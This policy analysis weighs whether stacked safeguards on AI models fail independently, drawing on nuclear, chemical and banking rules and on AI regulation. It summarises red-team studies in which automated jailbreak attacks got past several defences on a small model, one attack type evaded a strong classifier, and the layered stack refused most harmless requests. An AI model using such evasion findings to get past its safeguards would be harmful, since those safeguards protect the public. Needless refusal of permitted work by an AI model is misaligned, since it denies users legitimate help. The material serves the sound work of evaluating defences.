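A safeguard that fails one time in ten gives poor protection against a weapon, so developers combine several. A regulator who knew how often each one failed would still have to work out how often they all fail at once. Layer of protection analysis does this by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, which gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently.

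### What independence is worth

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely. Suppose refusal training misses 10 percent of dangerous requests and a classifier also misses 10 percent. If they are independent, the classifier catches nine in ten of the requests that get past refusal training, and only 1 percent get past both. If they tend to miss the same requests, more get through. The general formula is:

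joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if the safeguards are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If both miss rates are 10 percent, the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation | Requests that get past both | Share of refusal training's misses that the classifier catches |
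|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, an analyst who simply multiplied the two rates would understate the joint miss rate by a factor of 4.6.

The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if the techniques are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of them add no protection.

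### Shared failures in reactors

In nuclear engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several measures fail for the same reason. Two emergency pumps may both fail because they share a design fault, because the room they stand in floods, or because one maintenance crew made the same mistake on both.

The simplest way to account for shared causes of failure is the beta factor, the fraction of a pump's failures whose causes also disable every similar pump. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000 and the beta factor is a tenth. Shared causes then disable both pumps one time in 10,000. Each pump also fails for its own reasons nine times in 10,000, so the chance of both doing so at once is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The pumps therefore fail together about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third identical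 pump would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it as well. A different kind of pump, driven by a diesel engine instead of an electric motor, would probably help more.

When failures are rare, the beta factor is almost the same as the correlation in the formula. A correlation of 0.1 between two pumps that each fail one time in 1,000 also gives a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000. The same correlation between two safeguards that each miss 10 percent raises the joint miss rate only from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. Shared causes therefore matter most when the individual layers are good. If a developer made both safeguards ten times better, joint misses would fall a hundredfold if the safeguards were independent, but only about seventeenfold if the correlation stayed at 0.1.

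Analysts estimate the shared part from records. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at American reactors. Staff there classify each event and use the collection to calculate how often similar components fail together. The current figures are in the 2020 edition of the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*. Rowlands and El-Shanawany's *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* reports that British analysts normally use the beta factor for the country's gas-cooled reactors. They have considered a more detailed method that could borrow American and international figures for the types of component that gas-cooled and water-cooled reactors have in common.

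Estimates of shared failure rates are less certain than those for single pumps, because shared failures are rare. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, compared several estimation methods on simulated data, which they kept sparse to match the data analysts have. A regulator cannot estimate shared failure rates this way for AI safeguards, which lack even records of single failures.

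### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having several teams write the same program. In N-version programming, the versions run side by side and vote on each answer, so the majority overrules a version that gets it wrong. The idea came from the success of spare hardware. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that although hardware tends to fail independently when it wears out, faulty designs may not.

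Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

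One reason for the shared failures is that some problems are hard for everybody, so safeguards can fail together without having a flaw in common. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee set out the mathematics of this in 1985, and it applies to safeguards as well. Suppose a fifth of dangerous requests are hard to recognise. Refusal training and a classifier each miss half of the hard ones and catch all the others, so each misses 10 percent overall. Even if they fail independently on any given hard request, a quarter of the hard ones get past both, which is 5 percent of all dangerous requests. This is five times the 1 percent that an analyst would get by multiplying the overall rates.

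Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that the effect can also be reversed. If the classifier does well on the requests that refusal training handles badly, and vice versa, the two together do better than independence predicts. A developer who wants this has to choose layers that work by different methods, not just give the same task to different people.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment, but instead of students they used AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the same 200-case screen. In a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

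Many of the programs, including ones from different companies' tools and in different languages, made the same geometrical mistake. They had to check the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

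Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues found that, across every possible group of three programs, a group failed on an average of 131 of the million cases, compared with 387 for a single program. But the worst program alone failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. So most of the improvement seems to come from outvoting one bad program, and voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

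A broader test gave similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. They dropped the programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest in groups by voting on their outputs. Groups of five passed every test 91 percent of the time, against 88 percent for single programs. That improvement was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs from one model achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

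Groups from a single model were still more reliable, at 94 percent compared with 91 percent, perhaps because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the screen. A good layer can be more useful than a poor one even if only the poor one fails differently from the layer next to it.

Both studies suggest that different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, but they concern ordinary programming, where the inputs are random or chosen to test the program. The experiments also measured fairly common failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates that flight controls require, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Nuclear regulators are also wary of assuming independence when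 plants rely on software.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Security advice for language models commonly recommends stacking safeguards. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed report in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) that nobody had measured whether any pair of them fails on different inputs. They also found that independence could mean three different things here:

- Attackers may succeed on the same harmful tasks when they attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it.
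- A single prompt that gets past one safeguard may also get past another. This is the case that the formula describes.
- Attackers face all the safeguards at once in a working service, and the developer wants to know how often they get through.

Two safeguards' failures can overlap closely across tasks but hardly at all across prompts, so measuring one overlap cannot replace measuring the other. For example, both might fail on a question about a poison, but only when the attacker words it differently for each. An attacker facing both would then need one wording that defeats both, which may not exist.

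Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. The safeguards included a classifier, two filters that look for odd text, two detectors that read the model's internal state, and an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse. For each safeguard, they ran automated attacks three times to try to make the model carry out 100 harmful tasks.

Attacks may succeed on the same tasks simply because those tasks are easy, so correlations between safeguards need a baseline. With no safeguard in place, the correlation between the successes of separate runs of one attack was 0.62. The correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the pairs without the classifier. Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, while the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs, so no pair of safeguards was clearly more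 alike than two runs of one attack on an unprotected model.

This doesn't mean the safeguards were independent, since independent safeguards would have correlations near zero. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily the unprotected model complied on each task, the average correlation for pairs without the classifier fell by 71 percent. As with the students' programs, the layers seem to be correlated mostly because the same cases are hard for all of them. The experiment could not show whether protecting the same model also gives them shared weaknesses.

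The comparison on identical prompts was uninformative for a different reason. Four of the seven safeguards let the model's own answer through for almost all of the 800 prompts. Two of them never blocked anything, so they always failed together and their correlation was exactly 1.

The tests of combined safeguards matter most for regulatory credit. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against six of the safeguards, without the classifier.

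| How the success rate was obtained | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Measured with no safeguard | 74% |
| Measured with the best single safeguard of the six | 65% |
| Measured with all six together | 57% |
| Calculated from the tasks on which each safeguard failed alone | 47% |
| Calculated by multiplying the six separate success rates | 14% |

When attacked one at a time, all six safeguards failed on the same 47 percent of tasks. That figure already allows for correlation between tasks, but it still overstated the protection. The same method overstated the protection from four pairs of safeguards by 7 to 9 percentage points, and none of those pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

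Assuming full independence gives the 14 percent figure. That figure is so inaccurate partly because attacks fail on about a quarter of the tasks even with no safeguard, and each safeguard's score includes those failures. Multiplying the six scores therefore counts the model's own resistance six times. Layer of protection analysis rules out this kind of double counting.

The classifier provided nearly all of the protection from the seven safeguards. It cut successful attacks to 3 percent by itself, and all seven together cut them to 2 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful in this sample. But against another kind of automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, the classifier let through 19 percent. A developer who had tested it only against the first kind would have badly overestimated its effectiveness.

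The full stack of seven layers also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, compared with 60 in a calculation from the separate safeguards. Of those 83, 23 were requests that no safeguard refused on its own. The stack refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests chosen to test for excessive refusal, which is too many for a commercial service.

These results come from a small experiment. A second round on Llama 2, another 2023 model of the same size, gave too few successful attacks for most comparisons, but it confirmed that the calculation was too optimistic. For the six safeguards, the calculated figure was 1.3 percent and the measured figure was 6.3 percent. All the attacks were single messages, on one list of 100 tasks, and an automated grader judged the answers. The method also works badly on strong safeguards, because a safeguard that almost never fails gives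 too few failures to compare. Leading companies' safeguards may overlap less, or more. The experiment shows that a regulator should not accept a figure a developer calculated from separate tests when it could ask for a test of the whole service.

### Causes that AI safeguards share

Most safeguards on a hosted model depend on the same few things, and a fault in any of these can weaken several layers.

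Software safeguards may fail together because they depend on the model they guard. A developer may build its classifier by fine-tuning a smaller version of that model, so a phrase that misleads the model about what a user wants may also mislead the classifier. Detectors that read the internal state of the model depend on the model even more directly.

Shared training data can also cause two safeguards to fail together. If the developer trains both the refusals and the classifier on the same collection of dangerous requests, neither will have been trained on the kinds of requests the collection lacks. Buying a classifier from another company may not solve this. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models from different vendors are often trained on much the same public text, and cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that language models' mistakes become more alike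 as the models become more capable. The paper is about models that write and check software, and it reports no experiment of its own, but it proposes ways to test the claim.

The layers also share a developer. One team usually writes the policy that defines a dangerous request, and if it overlooks a kind of harm, the refusals, the classifier and the staff who review accounts will all miss it. The same managers may also relax several safeguards at once when a competitor releases a more permissive model. Dung and Mai describe this pressure as a "safety tax", meaning the performance or money given up to make a system safe. An organisation that will not accept this loss may abandon many techniques together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are common to several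 techniques. Their analysis was theoretical and covered training and design methods, not the filters and account checks around a finished model.

A configuration error is the most ordinary shared cause of failure. Suppose a developer claims that refusal training misses one dangerous request in 10, its classifier one in 100 and its account monitoring one in 10. If these failures were independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past all three. Now suppose that once a year an engineer's mistake sends all traffic for a day to an old test version of the service that has none of the three. If dangerous requests arrive evenly through the year, that day alone lets through one in 365. The joint miss rate is then about one in 350, and improving the classifier would barely change it.

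Theft of the weights is worse, because it strips away the classifier, the monitoring and the power to ban users all at once.

An attacker can also be a common cause of failure. A flood may reach two pumps in one room by chance, but an attacker can search for a prompt that gets past both the model's refusals and the classifier. The correlation between the two layers' failures that a developer measured on past attacks may therefore be too low for new ones.

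### What correlated layers still earn

Supporters of credit can accept all this and still argue that a correlated layer deserves some credit, because it usually stops some attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, adding the classifier cuts the miss rate from 10 percent to 4.6 percent, which would be worthwhile for fraud or harassment.

How much credit the classifier in the example gets depends on which industry's rules the regulator follows. Layer of protection analysis would give it no credit as a separate layer, because it misses 46 percent of the requests that get past refusal training, far above the one-in-ten limit. A reactor analyst would keep it in the calculation and use the joint failure rate of 4.6 percent. The reactor method seems fairer to the developer, but it needs a measured correlation. Reactor analysts take that from records, while an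 AI developer would have to get it from tests.

Such tests are feasible for safeguards that fail fairly often. A developer could send 1,000 dangerous requests to refusal training and the classifier separately and record which ones each misses. If each missed 10%, about 10 requests would get past both if the failures were independent, compared with about 46 at a correlation of 0.4, a difference too large to be luck. As with failure rates, the developer would have to repeat the test after each update. It would also have to test the two layers together, since they may interfere with each other as the seven did around Vicuna.

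Regulators could also give more credit to layers that work in different ways. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges checking an AI agent's proposed actions were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a fixed set of rules plus one judge was equivalent to about two. However, nobody was adapting attacks to beat either combination. Ghanem likewise expects conventional programs and mathematical proofs to restore independence for the kinds of fault they can detect.

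Using a different method is not enough by itself, though. The simplest safeguard around Vicuna used only statistics about the text, not an AI model, and blocked none of the tailored attacks, so it would fail the effectiveness test in layer of protection analysis.

Account checks also differ in how independent they are of other safeguards. If the developer bans an account only when the classifier flags it, the ban depends on the classifier, much as an alarm may depend on the sensor whose failure caused the spill. An identity check at signup fails for other reasons, such as a forged passport, so there is more reason to count it as a separate layer. Barriers outside the developer's control, such as a laboratory supplier that screens its orders, share even fewer causes of failure with the safeguards on the model.

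## How existing safety rules treat software and sabotage

Much of the protection that regulators deal with falls between the extremes of a dike and a classifier. Computers shut down reactors, guards protect nuclear plants from planned attacks, and operators have sometimes left physical safety equipment switched off for months.

### Software that shuts down a reactor

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when one goes out of range. Plants usually have several identical channels, often four, so that one broken sensor does no harm. According to the NRC, engineers could usually assume that any shared failure in older analog equipment would come from a slow process such as corrosion or early wear. Staff then had some chance of finding the first fault before the others developed. If four channels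 run the same program, a programming mistake that stops one from responding to a reading stops all four at the same moment.

The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out the policy that the agency adopted in 1993. An applicant had to show that the plant would cope with each accident in its safety analysis even if a shared failure affected the digital system at the same time. If the shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a "diverse means" of performing the same function or a different one that would also keep the plant safe. The applicant had to document why the same failure was unlikely to disable this backup. Operators also needed displays and controls, independent of the safety computer, to start the most important functions by hand.

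The policy allowed the backup to be ordinary equipment, not built to full nuclear standards, if its quality was good enough for the job. It also let applicants analyse shared software failures under realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones in the main safety analysis, because the Commission considered such failures less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. Applicants could still credit the software in the main analysis, but they had to show separately that the plant did not depend on it.

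By 2022 the agency's staff thought the policy too rigid, because it required a backup however small the risk. Dorman (2022) presented the staff's alternative to the Commission in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. An applicant could use a bounding assessment, which replaces the unknown probability of a software failure with a value that is almost certainly too high. Suppose a digital system starts emergency cooling after a type of pipe break expected once in ten million years. If the applicant assumes that the software fails every time and that each failure damages the core, the added risk is one damaged core in ten million years, which NRC guidance treats as very small. For a fault that occurs every ten years, the same assumptions would make the risk unacceptable, so the applicant would have to justify a lower bound or install a backup.

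The staff would not let applicants argue that good design had made a shared software failure less likely in the most important systems. Dorman reasoned that there was too little experience to give confidence in any such probability. The staff promised to inform the Commission before approving such an argument, if better experience ever made one possible.

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) searched 1,580 reports of significant events at American plants between 2016 and 2023. It found 43 that involved digital controls, 20 of them related to software. A broader industry database held 636 such events since 1997, but the records gave no cause for 109 of the 178 that involved software. Neither source consistently recorded how many devices were in service or how often they had worked, so nobody could turn the counts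 into a failure rate.

The Commission approved the staff's plan in May 2023, with changes. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the final wording. An applicant must still analyse each shared failure, but it may now show that the failure is not significant to risk, or that measures other than a diverse backup reasonably prevent or mitigate it. If it can show neither, it must provide the backup. The industry's trade association had asked for flexibility on the manual controls. The staff had refused, arguing that without them nobody could operate the critical functions after the computer failed. The Commission partly agreed with the industry, so an applicant may now propose an alternative to these controls if the plant is as safe overall.

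NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells the agency's reviewers to accept testing as ruling out a shared software failure only if the tests cover every possible combination of inputs in every possible sequence, on a system that accurately represents the one the plant will install. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer could test in under 20 minutes at a thousand per second. Testing every sequence of two combinations at that rate would take about 35 years. A ten-token request to a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary could take about 10⁴⁷ forms.

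Reviewers may also accept diversity inside the digital system if the different parts do not share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. For less important equipment, such as the control room chiller, they may accept a reasoned argument that failure is unlikely, based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. If the room gets too hot, staff can shut the reactor down. Reviewers cannot rely on an argument that failure is unlikely for the shutdown system itself.

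EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argues against diversity on the grounds that a second system adds complexity and does little against a mistake in the requirements, since both systems would carry out the same wrong instruction. This is a fair objection to a second computer program. The NRC also accepts an operator with a switch, if the operator has time to act, and the objection has less force there.

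An AI regulator who followed the NRC would let a developer rely on its classifier in daily use, but would also ask what happens if the classifier misses everything. The developer would need to show that the remaining harm was tolerable, or that a different kind of barrier would stop it.

### Integrity levels in chemical plants

Chemical plants use computers to close valves and stop pumps in an emergency. Two international standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. The company first works out how much protection it needs, then assigns the system one of four safety integrity levels. The levels below are for systems that rarely have to act.

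| Integrity level | Target probability of failure on demand | Who must assess the system, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | An independent person |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | An independent person or department, depending on the case |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | An independent department or organisation, depending on the case |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | An independent organisation |

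Engineers can calculate whether a hardware system meets its target. If a valve sticks unnoticed once every 100 years on average, and staff test it every year, a stuck valve goes undiscovered for half a year on average. The chance that it is stuck on a random day is about 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, which meets the target for level 2.

Software has no such failure rate to include in the calculation, so IEC 61508 prescribes how to develop it. The standard lists techniques for specifying, coding and testing software, and recommends more of them, more strongly, as the safety integrity level rises. It makes no recommendation at level 1 on formal methods, which describe a program in checkable mathematics, but highly recommends them at level 4. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above. A developer who follows the list for level 3 may claim that the software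 is fit for a level 3 system. Nobody has measured whether such software fails as rarely as the target requires, so that claim rests on engineering judgement.

Khlaaf calls this approach production excellence and argues that it is hard to extend to AI for two reasons. Many of the techniques, such as static analysis, which checks a program's code without running it, have no developed equivalent for a trained model. They also depend on engineers being able to work out what a system does from its design, but a machine-learning model's design determines only how it learns. A developer could follow every recommended practice in training a classifier and still not know which requests it will miss. Khlaaf, writing in 2023, suggests extending this rigour to the training data, where developers make choices that an assessor could inspect.

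IEC 61511 has a simpler rule for software not built to these standards, and it may be the more useful precedent. A company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective function in the ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day, however good the function's record. If a failure of the control system could itself start the accident, the company must assume such a failure at least once in about 11 years. It may count at most two such functions against one accident, and only one if a control system failure started the accident.

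A regulator could cap the credit for an AI safeguard in the same way without settling how often it fails. A factor of ten would be a reasonable starting point for people who ask once and give up, but it could be far too high for someone who keeps trying.

### The attacker in the nuclear security rules

American nuclear plants must also defend against sabotage. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes the attackers that a plant's security must be able to stop, known as the design basis threat. They are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They know which equipment to destroy, may have help from an employee, and can attack in one group or in several through different entrances. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. Details such as the number of attackers are classified.

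The rule does not give a probability of attack. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains the rule, describes a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks, but the study dealt with the size of the groups. The resulting threat is the largest adversary the Commission believes a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. The Commission did not try to describe the worst case, because people can always imagine a worse attack.

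Critics found the boundary arbitrary. Some wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report treated those attacks as four separate hijackings and another treated them as a single act by four teams. Others suspected that "reasonably" was meant to limit costs, which American law does not allow the NRC to consider when it sets the level of adequate protection. The agency denied this and pointed to legal limits on the weapons that private guards may carry. These limits also explain why a plant need not be able to shoot down an airliner. The NRC left defense against airliners to the military and airport security, but it ordered plants to prepare to keep the fuel cool after losing large areas to fire or explosion.

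A 2005 law requires the NRC to test each nuclear plant with a mock attack at least once every three years. A trained team tries to reach and destroy vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop it. The team adapts to the plant by studying its defences, then attacks in one group or splits up depending on where the plant looks weakest. A plant that does badly must strengthen its defences. The test favours the plant in one respect, since the plant knows weeks in advance that the team is coming.

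The same method could work for a hosted AI model. A regulator might specify an attacker with 50 accounts, two weeks and every published jailbreak, and hire people to play that attacker against the live service. It would need to revise this description often. The NRC has regularly reviewed its own since 1979, but the skills and tools of people who attack models change much faster than those of commandos. Another difference is that attackers who fail at a plant are likely to be killed or arrested, while someone who fails against a chatbot may lose an account.

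A nuclear plant whose guards pass a mock attack has met a security requirement, but its reactor stays in the same legal class, with the same rules on cooling and emergency planning. The NRC has relaxed security duties when the material itself was hard to misuse. In 2005 it let Duke Energy test four plutonium-bearing fuel assemblies at its Catawba plant without some of the usual protections against theft. Each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and less than 6 percent of the material was plutonium, so a thief would have had to steal a large quantity and then extract the plutonium. This resembles relaxing the rules for an AI model that lacks a dangerous ability more than for one that has the ability and a good filter.

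### Insurance for a bank's own failures

Banks hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This includes fraud, hacking and software failure, so it raises several of the same problems as AI safeguards. Under the Basel Committee's 2004 rules, a bank could calculate the required capital with its own model if its supervisor approved. The capital had to cover losses of a size expected in only one year in a thousand.

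A bank that used its own model to calculate its capital charge could reduce the charge if it had insurance, but by no more than 20 percent. If the model produced a charge of 500 million, the bank had to hold at least 400 million, even if its policies would have covered every loss. To count, a policy had to come from an independent insurer with a strong credit rating, and it could not exclude losses at a bank that had failed. The reduction also shrank as the policy neared expiry, reaching zero when 90 days remained. These conditions guarded against an insurer that disputed a claim, paid late or could not pay, and the cap limited the damage if they were not enough.

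The Committee later withdrew the approach. In a 2016 consultation it blamed the complexity of the method and the wide range of banks' modelling practices, which made their capital figures hard to compare and weakened confidence in them. The insurance credit disappeared with the models, although the Committee had no particular complaint about insurance. In 2017 the Committee finalised the replacement, a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses. Insurance now counts only after it has paid out, by reducing the losses on record. The EU and Britain left past losses out of the formula, so insurance does not lower the charge there.

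This history shows the problem with self-assessed credit. Each bank had to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss from perhaps a decade of data, and reasonable modellers reached very different answers. AI developers who estimated their own rates of successful misuse would have even less data and as much freedom in choosing methods. The 20 percent cap did not solve this problem, because it applied to a total that the bank had modelled itself.

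### Physical protection that was missing on the day

Physical safeguards can be absent too. On the night of 2 December 1984, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides. The resulting reaction heated the tank, and about 40 tonnes of gas drifted over the city and killed thousands of people.

The plant had several systems to prevent a gas release. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the liquid cold enough to slow any reaction, but managers had shut it down months before. The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, was on standby. Workers had disconnected the flare, a tower that burned off gas, to repair a pipe. The water sprays worked but did not reach the height where the gas came out. The refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of use for a shared reason, which was that the plant was losing money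 and had stopped production, so managers had little reason to spend money on keeping them ready. An analyst who assumed that each failed independently one time in ten would have put the chance of losing all three at one in 1,000, which was too low. The scrubber and flare were also too small for so large a release, so they would probably not have stopped it even in working order.

Union Carbide maintained that an employee had deliberately put the water in the tank at Bhopal. Others blamed careless washing of nearby pipes. In either case, the safety equipment would have had to handle the same runaway reaction, and it was not available.

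At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a single event defeated safeguards that were in working order. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami arrived, more than twice as high as the wave of about 6 metres that the plant's defences allowed for. The seawater flooded most of the generators. Two others stayed dry in a separate building and were cooled by air, so they did not need the seawater pumps that the wave destroyed, but the water flooded the electrical panels through which they supplied the reactors. Only one generator, at the sixth unit, kept running, and three reactors melted down.

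Three years earlier, the operator's own engineers had calculated that a wave of over 15 metres was possible, but the company had not acted on the figure. Even a very long record of generator starts would not have revealed the danger, because all the tests took place on dry floors. A developer that measures its safeguards only on ordinary traffic has the same gap in its evidence.

### Differences of degree and of kind

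The difference in permanence between physical mitigants and software safeguards is partly one of degree. The refrigeration at Bhopal was as easy to switch off as a classifier, and it stayed off for months. Switching off a classifier leaves less for an inspector to see, but requiring tamper-proof logs would close much of that gap for hosted models. For open-weight models the difference is one of kind, because a developer cannot restore refusals that someone has removed from their own copy, whereas Bhopal's managers could have restarted the refrigeration unit.

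Existing safety rules already cover software without a known failure rate. Regulators license reactors that run on software whose chance of shared failure nobody can state, and they let chemical companies rely on software whose failure rate no one has measured. They assume the software will fail, limit how much risk reduction they credit to it, or control how engineers write the code. Controlling how engineers write the code requires a specification. A reactor's protection system has a short list of conditions in which it must act, but no one has a complete list of the requests a model should refuse, so AI safeguards lack a complete specification as well as failure data.

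A single cause can disable several layers of protection, whether they are physical or software. Fukushima's generators were more varied than many stacks of AI safeguards, but they still failed because they shared electrical panels. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so software is especially prone to this kind of failure, but nuclear regulators already treat it that way.

The NRC's approach to attackers who adapt transfers only partly to AI models. Guards at a nuclear plant face opponents who study them, so the NRC defines a fixed adversary for plants to defend against and tests the guards in live exercises. That approach would work reasonably well for a hosted model. But a team that finds a way into one plant still has to travel, armed, to the next and face different defences there, whereas people can share a jailbreak in a message. The nearest precedent for a threat that exceeds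 the owner's defences is an attack by airliner. The NRC left defence against that to the military and required plants to prepare for the damage. No other body is in a position to guard the weights of an open-weight model, and preparing for the damage means protecting the materials and targets that a misuser would still have to reach.

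## How AI rules have treated safeguards so far

AI rules are much newer than the rules for reactors and chemical plants. The five below are the main ones in the United States and Europe. None of their published texts lets a developer move a model into a class with lighter rules by adding a safeguard.

| Rule | What puts a model in the class | How safeguards come in |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Dangerous abilities, with 10²⁶ training operations as the working test | Developers had to report them |
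| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Result on a classified test of hacking ability | Unpublished |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | Developers must reduce the model's risks |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Developers must publish how they use them |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Much as in California |

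### Two American executive orders

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 defined dual-use foundation models as large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so, for example by helping non-experts make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. A model met this definition "even if" its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against dangerous use.

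The clause about modification would have covered most open-weight models by itself, because their refusals are easy to remove. NTIA made the same point about the "superficial safeguards" on open models. The sentence about safeguards also covered hosted models behind a classifier that no customer could switch off.

Until the Commerce Department set a more precise test, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to give the government the results of red-team tests on their models, describe what they had done to improve those results, and explain how they protected the weights. The government would therefore have learned about a good safeguard, but the safeguard would not have exempted the developer from reporting.

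President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and signed his own in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

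The order did not define the class further. Agencies had until 1 August to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They finished in early August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the result. Axios reported in September that companies had seen the final document at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

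The public knows of the definition only through unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The definition excludes open models, so the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove get no review. A defender could answer that the review exists to give operators of critical infrastructure a head start, and that restricting a model anyone can already download would make little sense.

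Whether a safeguard can lower a model's designation under this order depends on which version of the model the government tests. Suppose a model finds serious software flaws when its classifier is off and almost none when it is on. The model would exceed the threshold if tested without the classifier but might not if tested with it, in which case the classifier would have lowered its designation. The order refers only to the capabilities of models, which suggests testing them without safeguards. But Axios also reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and a nearly finished model has usually already had refusal training.

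In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues that the government could settle such questions without revealing secrets. De Mooy points out that export rules have long published the encryption key length or processor speed at which controls begin, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A published threshold for AI would be useful to a developer only if it also specified whether the model is tested with safeguards on or off.

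In September 2026, the White House addressed safeguards more directly through a one-page accord signed by six companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, and accept outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they later agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December. These commitments are voluntary and apply equally whatever a company's models can do, so the accord contains no designation that a safeguard could lower.

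### The EU and two American states

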